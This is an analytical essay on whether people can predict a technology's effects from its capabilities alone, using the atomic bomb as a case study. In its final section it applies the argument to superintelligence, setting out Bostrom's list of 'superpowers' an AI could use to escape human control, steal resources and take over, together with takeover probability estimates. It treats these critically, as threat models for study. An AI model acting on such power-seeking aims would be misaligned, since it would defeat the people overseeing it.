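# Reasoning about powerful technology from what it can do: the nuclear bomb, advanced AI and the limits of the analogy

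## The argument and the two uses made of the bomb

In August 1945, a person who knew that a single aircraft could destroy a city could draw conclusions about war without knowing anything about nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that gives the bomb its energy. An attacker no longer needed a fleet of bombers. A surprise attack could do as much damage in a morning as had previously taken months, and a small country with a few bombs could threaten a large one.

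Many people now argue the same way about advanced artificial intelligence. They say that someone who cannot explain how the systems work can still reason about their consequences, given a description of what the systems can do. People often bring up the bomb in these discussions, for two different purposes that they tend to conflate.

Most Americans in 1945 really were in the position of that imagined person. Truman (1945), in *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, gave them their first official notice of the weapon, and gave it in terms of effects: one airplane, one bomb, more power than 20,000 tons of TNT, over two thousand times the blast of the largest bomb used before. On how it worked, Truman said only that it tapped a fundamental force of nature, the same one that powers the sun, and declined to describe how the United States made it. (The sun actually runs on fusion, the joining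 of light nuclei. A reader who took the remark literally would have had the wrong physics and the right idea about what could happen to a city.)

### Capability and mechanism

A technology's *capability* is what it can do, and its *mechanism* is the physics, design or algorithm that lets it do so. A refrigerator can keep food cold day and night. Its mechanism is a compressor that pumps a fluid round a loop. The fluid takes up heat as it evaporates inside the cabinet and gives off heat as it condenses outside. Someone in 1920 who knew only that the machine kept food cold could have guessed that families would shop less often and that the iceman would go out of business. That is an *inference from capability*, a prediction of effects that makes no use of the mechanism. The same person could not have guessed that refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, because that damage came from the chemistry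 of the fluid.

Nuclear fission was used in a bomb less than seven years after its discovery. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons in Berlin when they found what looked like barium, a much lighter element. The American Physical Society's *December 1938* recounts how the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If each split causes more than one other on average, the number of splits multiplies. In a bomb, this happens fast enough to release an enormous amount of energy before the material blows itself apart.

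The United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, according to *International Day against Nuclear Tests*, a page from the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the test ban.

The two bombs dropped on Japan had different designs. One fired a piece of uranium-235 into another, as if down a gun barrel, and the other used explosives to crush plutonium inwards. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the routes to them as completely different processes. Yet anyone thinking about the future of war could treat them as the same weapon. By Ord's figures, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. So the mechanism can still matter through its effect on cost, and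 much of people's reasoning in 1945 depended on cost.

### The argument in steps

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. What a technology does to the world depends mainly on what it can do, who can get it and at what price. Its inner workings matter mostly by way of these.
2. People can learn these facts without understanding the mechanism, because specialists can report them or because the facts are there for anyone to see.
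3. A person who has these facts, and who knows something about how governments, armies and ordinary people behave, can reason soundly about the effects.
4. The atomic bomb bears this out. In 1945 and 1946, people who could not have explained fission reasoned soundly about what it would mean for war and politics.
5. People can likewise describe what advanced AI can do, or might come to do, without explaining how it works.

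*Conclusion:* people who do not understand how advanced AI works can reason soundly about its effects on the world.

The word "mainly" in the first premise allows for exceptions like the ozone layer, and much depends on how common they are. "Soundly" is weaker than "correctly", since a careful reasoner can still be surprised. The conclusion concerns what would follow if AI had some capability. It leaves open whether or when AI will get it, which may well be a question for people who know the mechanism. The claim about 1945 is evidence for the general claim. If historians showed that everyone who did not know physics had reasoned badly about the bomb, the general claim would lose its best-known support, though it could still be true of other technologies.

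*The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) includes a good example of this reasoning, a memorandum that Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, took to Truman on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks into Truman's presidency. Stimson started from the power of the weapon, "one bomb of which could destroy a whole city". He argued that only the United States could build it, and that this would remain true for some years but not indefinitely, because scientists in many countries knew parts of the work and would probably find cheaper methods. Smaller nations, or even groups, might then be able to make bombs. One of them could build the weapon in secret, use it without warning, and perhaps conquer a much larger country within days. He concluded that any system of control would need rights of inspection that no government had ever contemplated.

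Almost none of Stimson's argument depends on nuclear physics, but it relies on more than what the bomb could do. To get from one American bomb to bombs in the hands of small nations, he needed a forecast about production methods and raw materials. Stimson was a layman, but on such matters he could consult some of the best technical advisers in the world, including General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

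In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell passed over the newspaper diagrams of "protons and neutrons doing their stuff" and asked how difficult atomic bombs were to make. He gathered from Truman's remarks, and from comments on them, that the bombs were fantastically expensive and that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort. He then applied what he thought was a general rule of history: when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, power gathers in a few hands, and when it is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance. By this rule, tanks and bombing planes favour the strong, while muskets and hand grenades favour the weak.

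So he expected two or three huge states, each able to kill millions in seconds and each unable to conquer the others. He thought they would most likely agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another, and would settle into a permanent state of "cold war". Had the bomb been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have brought back barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. His prediction therefore depended on how difficult the bomb was to manufacture, and he could reach it without understanding the physics.

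Some of the people who understood the physics held a view close to premises 2 and 3. Smyth (1945) wrote *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the government released within about a week of Hiroshima. He said that the average citizen could not be expected to understand how the bomb worked, but that engineers and scientists could explain its "potentialities" to everyone else. In the last chapter, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces as *General Summary* (1945), he wrote that the questions the bomb raised "are not technical questions; they are political and social questions". On this view, citizens judge these questions but rely on specialists for an honest account of what the weapon can do.

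In June 1945, four of the project's leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, told Stimson's advisory committee that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems. Yet in the same report they said they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly, and their modesty about politics is not evidence that other people were better at it.

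The laypeople in this argument were experts in politics, not members of the general public. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) was written by scholars of international relations and is mostly remembered for the naval historian Bernard Brodie's essay on deterrence. In his introduction to an early draft, Frederick Dunn assigned control of the bomb to "the experts in political relationships" rather than to physicists and military strategists. Dunn also said that people without technical knowledge could not judge whether inspectors could catch a country making bombs in secret, because scientists disagreed and too little information had been released for a layman to decide who was right.

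### The bomb as an example and the bomb as an analogy

The numbered argument uses the bomb as an example to show that people can reason well about the effects of something without understanding how it works. Another technology, such as the refrigerator, would serve equally well if people who did not understand its workings had shown good foresight about it. This use of the bomb does not require AI to resemble one.

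The other use, reasoning by analogy, does require a resemblance. Someone expects what was true of nuclear weapons to be true of AI, such as an arms race, a small group of owners or a role for international inspectors. The familiar case one reasons from is the *source* (psychologists also say "base"), and the case one reasons about is the *target*. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of explaining an electric circuit, the target, by comparing it to a plumbing system, the source. The two need not look alike, but according to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, they must share a system of relations. An objection to the nuclear analogy therefore has to identify a *disanalogy*, a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion someone wants to draw, and it is not enough to point out that AI does not explode.

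Orwell's essay shows the difference between the two uses. Even if he was right about everything, that would support reasoning without the physics, but it would not show that two or three super-states will own advanced AI and tacitly agree never to use it on each other. He predicted a small number of owners because the bomb was expensive, and the costs of AI are structured differently. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, do find a similarity in the inputs. Training an advanced model takes specialised chips, much as a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. But once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading. Because such a model costs a fortune to make and almost nothing to copy, it fits neither Orwell's expensive battleship nor his cheap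 alarm clock. Applying his rule to the facts about AI might well produce a different forecast from his, and would follow his method more faithfully than borrowing his conclusion.

AI Impacts, in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, estimates that nuclear weapons raised explosive power by around a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but warns against inferring that AI is especially likely to arrive as abruptly. A layperson in 1945 could have reasoned correctly about what such a jump meant for war without learning anything about whether another technology would jump too.

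The comparison between chips and enriched uranium would also be no weaker if everyone who didn't know physics had been completely wrong about the bomb in 1945.

People also differ in how much they expect the analogy to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes a heuristic role, in which an analogy suggests ideas to investigate, from a justificatory role, in which it is meant to support a conclusion, though it notes that the two are hard to separate fully. Ord mostly uses the analogy heuristically. He presents the bomb as a traveller's account of "a nearby land" rather than a map, and he lists disanalogies at the outset: the new technologies are not weapons, the world is not on the brink of total war, and companies may do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s. An analogy used this way can be useful even if most of its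 suggestions turn out not to apply. Someone who claims that AI *will* produce a nuclear-style standoff because the bomb did needs much stronger evidence that the comparison holds.

### What evidence bears on each

Testing the analogy requires studying AI as well as reading Stimson, to see whether whatever produced a given result in the nuclear case is also at work in AI. Klyman and Piliero rightly compare the two technologies feature by feature, including features that bear directly on whether nuclear-style controls would work. For instance, a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check for enrichment to that level. They find no similar dividing line in AI, where the system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help someone make a nerve agent. They also note that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and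 governments built two.

Testing the claim that laypeople can reason soundly about a powerful technology requires comparing dated predictions, made by people who didn't know how the technology worked, with what happened and, ideally, with what specialists predicted at the time. The comparison must include predictions that failed. Orwell's essay is a poor sample because people still read it partly because it seems so prescient, and Stimson's memorandum is a poor one because he had extensive expert advice.

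A survey of the general public avoids the first problem, though not the second. Eberhart (1947) reported on interviews with Americans in the summer of 1946, when 98 percent had heard of the bomb. At least a quarter would not guess how long other countries would take to make one. Of everyone asked, only 2 percent said it would never happen, and 5 percent said it would take ten years or "a long time". The Soviet test came three years later, so the public did well on this question. But Eberhart thought the answers showed that experts' conjectures had reached a wide audience. If so, they are better evidence that people had listened to experts than that they had reasoned well themselves.

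The public had listened less to the authorities about defence against the bomb. The authorities were pessimistic, but well over a third of the people interviewed believed that the United States would develop a defence before other countries could make the bomb, which it did not. They argued that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defence against it. Many people who wanted to keep the secret of the bomb from the United Nations had just said that other countries would soon be able to build one, without noticing that this affected how much the secret was worth. A course in nuclear physics might have helped with the first mistake, but it is hard to see how it would have helped with the second.

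## When a capability is enough to predict an effect

Once someone knows what the nuclear bomb can do, a course in nuclear physics can improve their predictions about some of its effects but not others.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this idea precise in a 1956 book. One fact *screens off* another if, once someone knows the first, learning the second does not change the probability of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates this with HIV. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. So among people who have the virus, those who caught it through sex should be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way.

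For a technology, the capability takes the place of the virus:

P(effect | capability, mechanism) = P(effect | capability)

The upright bar means "given". The equation means that someone who knows what the technology can do should give the effect the same probability whether or not they also know how it works. The mechanism still matters, since without it there would be no capability. But the equation holds when the mechanism affects the outcome only through the capability, and generally fails if the mechanism also affects the outcome in some other way.

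Suppose refrigerators arrive in 100 towns. In 40 towns the machines use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone when they leak, and in 60 they use ammonia. Ten years later the iceman has gone out of business in 36 of the CFC towns and 54 of the ammonia towns, which is 90 percent of each group. A forecaster who knows only that the machines keep food cold should give a 90 percent chance that a town's iceman will go out of business, and learning which fluid the machines use should not change that estimate.

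Refrigerators harm the ozone layer in all 40 of the CFC towns and in none of the others. A forecaster who knows only that a town's refrigerators keep food cold should put the chance of this harm at 40 percent, then change it to 100 percent or zero on learning which fluid they use. The capability is the same in both calculations, so whether it is enough depends on which effect the forecaster wants to predict.

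The equation also assumes that the technology has the capability. Before anyone has seen a technology work, its mechanism may be the only evidence that it will. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Nielsen thinks this was less foolish than it now sounds. The Hiroshima bomb brought two inert pieces of material together very fast, and nothing in the study of ordinary explosives suggests that this would flatten a city. It took new physics to make the idea plausible until 6 August 1945, after which anyone could read in a newspaper that the bomb had worked.

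### Arguing from one case to another

People also reason from one case to another, concluding that one bomb will have a certain effect because another did. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) examines what a person must already know for such an argument to be valid.

In their example, Bob and John both own a 1982 Ford Mustang of the same version. If one car is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, the other could be any colour. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the degree of similarity cannot explain why only the argument about price is good. That argument relies on background knowledge that make, model, year, engine and condition determine a car's price but not its colour.

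Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a *determination rule*. If F stands for the features that do the settling and G for the feature someone wants to infer, the rule for any two things x and y is:

F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

If two things agree on F, they also agree on G. This rule guarantees the conclusion, but the source is still needed to find the value of G. Someone who already knew that every such Mustang was worth $3,500 would have no reason to look at Bob's. With only the determination rule, they know that the two prices match but have to look at Bob's car to learn the price.

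Davies and Russell built the rule into a computer program. In one example, the program has to find the native language of Jack, who is British, male and six feet tall. Its records include Giuseppe, an Italian who is also male and six feet tall, and Jill, who is British. Because the program has the rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), it ignores Giuseppe's record, uses Jill's and returns English. The program contains no theory of how a country comes to have its language, and people who make the same inference don't have one either. Someone who reasons from a capability is in much the same position. They need to know which facts determine the effect, but not how those facts determine it.

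If a capability determines an effect in this sense, it also screens off the mechanism, because once the capability is fixed, the mechanism can't change the effect. But a capability can screen off the mechanism without determining the effect. In the invented towns, the fluid made no difference to an iceman's chances of surviving, but no rule fixed which icemen would survive. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a statistical counterpart of determination, called "uniformity", for reasoning with probabilities.

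Davies and Russell left open the problem of how to find a determination rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy argues that establishing one is at least as hard as justifying the analogy itself. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller. He had no list of everything that determines whether a drug relieves pain, so his analogy would not count as sound if soundness required one.

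Philosophers of science have proposed less demanding tests for arguments by analogy. In 1966 Mary Hesse set three conditions: the two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected in the source to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack something essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these conditions rule out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points.

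Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogical arguments sets two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred one in the source case, whether by cause, correlation or mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no known difference that would break it. Counting similarities can't replace these conditions. Microbes live in a frozen Antarctic lake, and Mars today resembles that lake more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the extra resemblance makes life on Mars today less likely.

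If an analogy passes Bartha's test, its conclusion deserves investigation but is not necessarily probable. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, an article in the journal *Dialogue*, criticizes tests of this kind for relying on ambiguous words such as "essential" and "critical". The criticism is fair in general, though in a worked example it is often clear which differences are critical.

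### Five hundred bombers

One example is the claim that defence by attrition fails against atomic bombs because one bomb destroys a city. Defence by attrition means shooting down some of the bombers on every raid until the attacker can no longer continue.

Brodie wrote in his 1946 essay that one aircraft carrying an atomic bomb could destroy a city like Hiroshima in one flight (a *sortie*), a job that took at least 500 sorties with ordinary bombs. Some Army Air Forces officers, hoping to play down the new weapon, had told the press that two days of routine bombing could have done as much damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but added that if those 500 bombers had carried atomic bombs, they could have destroyed 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same two days.

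Suppose 500 aircraft set out, the defenders stop some of them before they drop any bombs, and each atomic bomb that gets through destroys a different city.

| Share of aircraft stopped | Aircraft that get through | Damage with ordinary bombs | Damage with atomic bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 450 | nine-tenths of one city | 450 cities |
| 90 percent | 50 | one-tenth of one city | 50 cities |

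The strong defence cuts the damage by the same proportion under either weapon, compared with the weak one. It leaves an ordinary raid almost harmless, but an atomic raid still destroys fifty cities. The defenders would have to stop 4,999 of every 5,000 aircraft to hold the atomic damage to a tenth of a city on average. If they stopped 99 in 100, five would still get through on average, and the chance of losing at least one city would be above 99 percent, assuming each aircraft got through or was stopped independently of the others.

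Against ordinary bombs, even the weak defence works by attrition over many raids, though it looks useless in the table. If the attacker loses a tenth of its aircraft in each raid and cannot replace them, fewer than half are left after seven raids. If the raids continued until no aircraft remained, the whole campaign would destroy about nine cities. The atomic attacker destroys 450 cities on the first day and does not need further raids.

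The calculation uses the number of aircraft, the share stopped and the damage each one does. It requires no nuclear physics and gives the same result for the uranium and plutonium bombs, so here the capability does screen off the mechanism. The three numbers also work as a determination rule, since two raids that match on all three will do the same damage. Evidence about one bomb design therefore carries over to the other, but the defenders' experience of ordinary raids does not, because one of the numbers has changed by a factor of 500.

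Hesse's and Bartha's tests lead to the same answer and explain it. Losing a tenth of the force on each raid defeated an attacker only because the attacker had to keep returning. An atomic raid in 1946 would have had much in common with an ordinary one, including the aircraft, the crews, and the guns and fighters opposing them. Those similarities would not make such losses lead to defeat if the attacker did not need to return.

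The arithmetic uses only facts about atomic raids, so the conclusion follows without an earlier case. By Davies and Russell's standard, the argument is therefore not an analogy.

The argument assumes that someone has 500 atomic bombs, which nobody had in 1946. If an attacker has only five and hides them among 500 aircraft, a defence that stops 10 percent of the aircraft still loses four or five cities. A defence that stops 90 percent loses half a city on average and has a 59 percent chance of losing none, so attrition is well worth attempting. How many bombs an attacker has depends on how hard it is to produce the uranium or plutonium, which can't be inferred from the explosive power of a single bomb.

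### Where the mechanism comes back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, a scenario he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose he had found that anyone could set one off by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to keep the discovery secret without revealing it to them, and sooner or later any inventive student could work it out. Governments could not get rid of metal, but they might ban glass and batteries, raid houses to find them and execute people for owning them. Even in this outcome, which Bostrom presents as the optimistic one, many cities would be destroyed.

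If a student could make a nuclear bomb, the explosion would be no bigger than it is now. One bomb could still destroy a city, and Brodie's arithmetic for 500 bombs would be the same. But Orwell's two or three huge states, each with its own bombs, would be impossible. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote.

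No one could have worked out the price of a nuclear weapon from its power, either. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a thousand tons of TNT would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale prices, while one modern American bomb cost only about $8,000 per thousand tons, including development. So the energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Nielsen considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium.

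Bostrom generalised the thought experiment into the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He argues that states currently cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, that the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

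His predictions depend on both destructive power and ease of use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, he thinks most cities might well survive. If the same five people needed a year to make a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Both predictions describe what would happen if the capability existed, and leave open whether the world is heading towards it. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that it is, and says he has not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm.

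Ease of detection can matter as much as ease of manufacture. During the Cold War, each superpower came to expect that some of the other's weapons, especially those on submarines, would survive a surprise attack and strike back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and warheads easier to destroy with a nearby nuclear blast. Whichever side struck first might then have come through relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have led to war. The bombs in this scenario are as destructive to cities as real ones. The differences mostly concern how well oceans hide submarines and how well sensors detect launches, so a person could know everything about the bomb and still overlook them.

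Side effects are even harder to predict, because they may have nothing to do with what the technology is for. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb whose designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons (million tons of TNT), with a possible range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium in the bomb would take part in the reaction. The other form contributed even more energy, which raised the yield to 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Someone who knew only that the bomb made a very large explosion would have had no reason to think about fallout.

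The bomber calculation treats the share of aircraft that defences stop as known. Someone has to find out that share, which depends on radar, fighters and guns as well as on the weapon. Nielsen argues that a technology's destructive power is "not purely intrinsic" for this reason. Fire does much less harm where people have fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

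### Adding the missing facts to the description

A defender of the argument can reply that all these facts belong in the description of the technology. The first premise already mentions who can get it and at what price, and there is no obvious reason to leave out the other facts. If the bomb is described as a weapon that destroys a city, takes years and a huge industrial effort to build, and needs a material that few countries can make, the prediction about students no longer follows. Learning *why* the material is hard to make would then add little.

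This reply risks being unfalsifiable. If anything that turns out to matter is added to the "capability" afterwards, then capability screens off mechanism by definition, and the premise is uninformative. To give the claim content, the reasoner has to fix the list of facts before seeing the outcome, and each fact has to be something a person can learn without studying the mechanism.

Cost, materials and building time meet that standard, as Orwell's essay showed. Davies and Russell suggest that experts may find it easier to name the factors in a decision than to give a complete theory of it, and a layperson needs only a list of factors here. The reply therefore works for these facts, but it gives up the simpler idea that knowing what a weapon can do is enough. It also makes the layperson depend on specialists, as Dunn had conceded about inspection.

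The reply accounts less well for change over time. A cost applies to a particular year and method, and judging whether a cheaper method is coming requires understanding the methods. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's advice that researchers should not work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Someone who knew only what bombs do and what they cost today could not see the point of that advice.

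The defender has to concede the most about side effects, because a layperson cannot ask about a danger nobody has thought of. Medical researchers face the same problem with new drugs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main reasons they test drugs on animals is to catch reactions that theory did not anticipate. Specialists are also sometimes wrong about questions that laypeople do know to ask. A week before the Castle Bravo test, the bomb's designers would have predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at the most.

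## The argument applied to advanced AI

In August 1945, people reasoned from a weapon that had already destroyed a city. People who reason about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, have no such system to look at, so they start by supposing one. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some future AI system is far better than people, even people working together, at planning, science and persuasion.
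2. The system pursues some aim that conflicts with what people want.
3. When two sides want incompatible things, the side that is far better at planning, science and persuasion usually gets its way.

*Conclusion:* the system will probably get its way, whatever algorithm it runs on.

None of these steps is specific to neural networks, so someone who accepts them should accept the conclusion for a language model, a simulated brain or a design that nobody has invented yet.

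The third step draws on what humans have done to the rest of the planet. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine as examples of humans' unusual control over their surroundings. He attributes this control to human cognitive abilities, combined with the culture and technology that people inherit and create. The human brain has a limited number of cells, a limited energy supply and slow signals, and an artificial system need not share those limits. Bostrom sometimes compares people with gorillas, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Both are primates, but humans dominate the planet and gorillas are close to extinction. What happens to gorillas now depends largely on what people can do and choose to do, and knowing how human brains work would be little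 help in predicting it.

### Bostrom's superpowers

"Better at planning" is vague, and a test score would not make it much clearer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines finding out that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and says we would still have no idea what it could actually do. So he describes the capability by task instead. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists his six "cognitive superpowers" and what an AI trying to take control of the world could use them for:

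| Superpower | Use |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to pay for the rest |

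Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. An AI that could beat any individual hacker would not qualify. This high standard makes the third step hard to deny, at least for contests that depend on these skills, but it also makes the first step harder to satisfy. The argument applies much less to an AI that is only somewhat better than people at some of these tasks.

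Brodie could measure the atomic bomber's advantage by counting flights, but nobody has a unit for measuring social manipulation. Benthall (2017) complains in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three meanings of the word in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. The list of superpowers avoids some of this confusion because people can consider each task separately.

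How a system would get these powers is a different matter. Bostrom models it with an equation:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system does much of the work itself, O rises with I, and intelligence grows exponentially as long as R stays constant. Benthall points out that R may also rise, because the easy improvements tend to come first. If O and R both rise linearly with I, the rate of improvement levels off and there is no explosion. Choosing between these models requires knowledge of how AI research works, just as it took physics to know that the first bomb would go off. But the choice affects whether the first step will come true, not what would follow if it did.

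### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, make the argument with chess. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a match against the chess program Stockfish 17. They could not predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win. Similarly, they expect that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its individual actions will become harder to predict, but its success in reaching the outcome it is steering towards will become easier to predict.

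This can look contradictory, since the moves determine the result. Suppose Stockfish gives away its queen for no visible reason. A spectator would call the move a blunder if a beginner played it, but when Stockfish plays it, they should conclude that they have missed something in the position. Their forecast of the result relies on the program's record, and their own analysis of the board adds very little.

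The standard chess rating system calculates ratings from results alone, and a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 percent of the points. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched huge numbers of positions and judged them largely by rules that people had written. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. A human opponent would lose to either, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which program is playing, just as Brodie didn't need to know whether a bomb used uranium or plutonium.

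People sometimes make the same point with an imaginary war between sixteenth-century Britain and today's United States. An American might be able to explain a nuclear bomb to a Tudor gunner, who would know about guns but not about Newton's physics. The explanation would not change who won, and the gunner could predict the result without it once he knew what the bomb did to cities.

The war example assumes that the Americans want to fight and are willing to use what they have, and the chess example assumes a fair starting position. If Stockfish has only a king, anyone who has a king and a queen and knows the basic checkmate will beat it. An AI might start with no money, army or legal rights, and the chess example cannot show whether its skill would make up for that.

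### What the algorithm adds

In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why anyone should learn how AI works if the outcome doesn't depend on the algorithm. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Yudkowsky recalls a conference on AI policy in Washington where two people asked him to explain transformers, the design that current language models use. They turned out to be AI programmers who were asking everyone there the same question, and he was the first who could answer it. This worried him a bit, though he and Soares doubt that most people in AI policy need the details.

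They do think policymakers need some technical facts. Developers first train a model and then run it, so a treaty could have separate rules for each stage, but a new algorithm might remove that separation. Policymakers should also know that standard transformers need much more computation as they take in more text. Without some clever improvement, a project ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much. It also helps to know that a handful of people at Google invented the transformer, a fairly simple design that greatly improved on earlier ones, because another breakthrough might come the same way.

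However, they say that a policymaker probably doesn't need to be able to sketch the matrices inside a transformer, although they would like at least one person in a group of dozens to be able to. Yudkowsky cannot draw a component called SwiGLU from memory, because its details seemed irrelevant to anything larger. He finds it more informative that the paper introducing SwiGLU did not explain why it works and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

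Most of the relevant facts are about cost, timing and control. A layperson can learn these from a specialist, just as Orwell learned from others that the bomb was expensive. The exception is the warning that a new algorithm could make a treaty obsolete, because somebody has to follow the research closely enough to notice when that happens.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to experts who say that only people at the cutting edge could know whether AI is likely to destroy humanity. They say that an expert with real knowledge can usually point to a formula or an experiment and explain what outsiders have missed. They cannot think offhand of a case in which experts said their knowledge was wholly inaccessible to technically literate outsiders and then turned out to be right.

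This is a reasonable demand to make both of people who say AI is safe and of people who predict disaster. It works less well when the evidence is secret rather than difficult, which was part of Dunn's worry about inspection. AI companies keep some models and test results to themselves, so an employee who claims to know something they can't share may be telling the truth.

### The missing premise about aims

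A bomb has no aims, so people who predicted its effects in 1945 relied on what they knew about the aims of governments. In Stimson's scenario, a small nation attacks a larger one without warning because its leaders want to conquer it. Bostrom has written that "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb", but the danger in that image is an accident, which doesn't require the bomb to have aims.

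The AI argument needs the second step, a claim about *propensity*, which means what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Capability alone does not establish propensity. A programmer could use Stockfish's skill at judging positions to choose the worst move every time. The new program would understand chess as well as Stockfish does, but it would lose. Benthall's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument includes separate propositions about goals. One is that any intelligent system will try to become more intelligent as a means to its other goals, and another is that a machine's goals are unlikely to match human values.

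The probability of a takeover by an AI is:

P(takeover) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose a system that tried to take over would succeed nine times out of ten. The chance of a takeover is 72 percent if there is an 80 percent chance that the system tries, but only 0.9 percent if there is a 1 percent chance that it tries, even though the system is equally capable in both cases.

The two factors are linked, however. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carlsmith said that whether an AI seeks power depends on what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternatives are. A more capable system is more likely to succeed, so values that restrain a weak system might not restrain a strong one.

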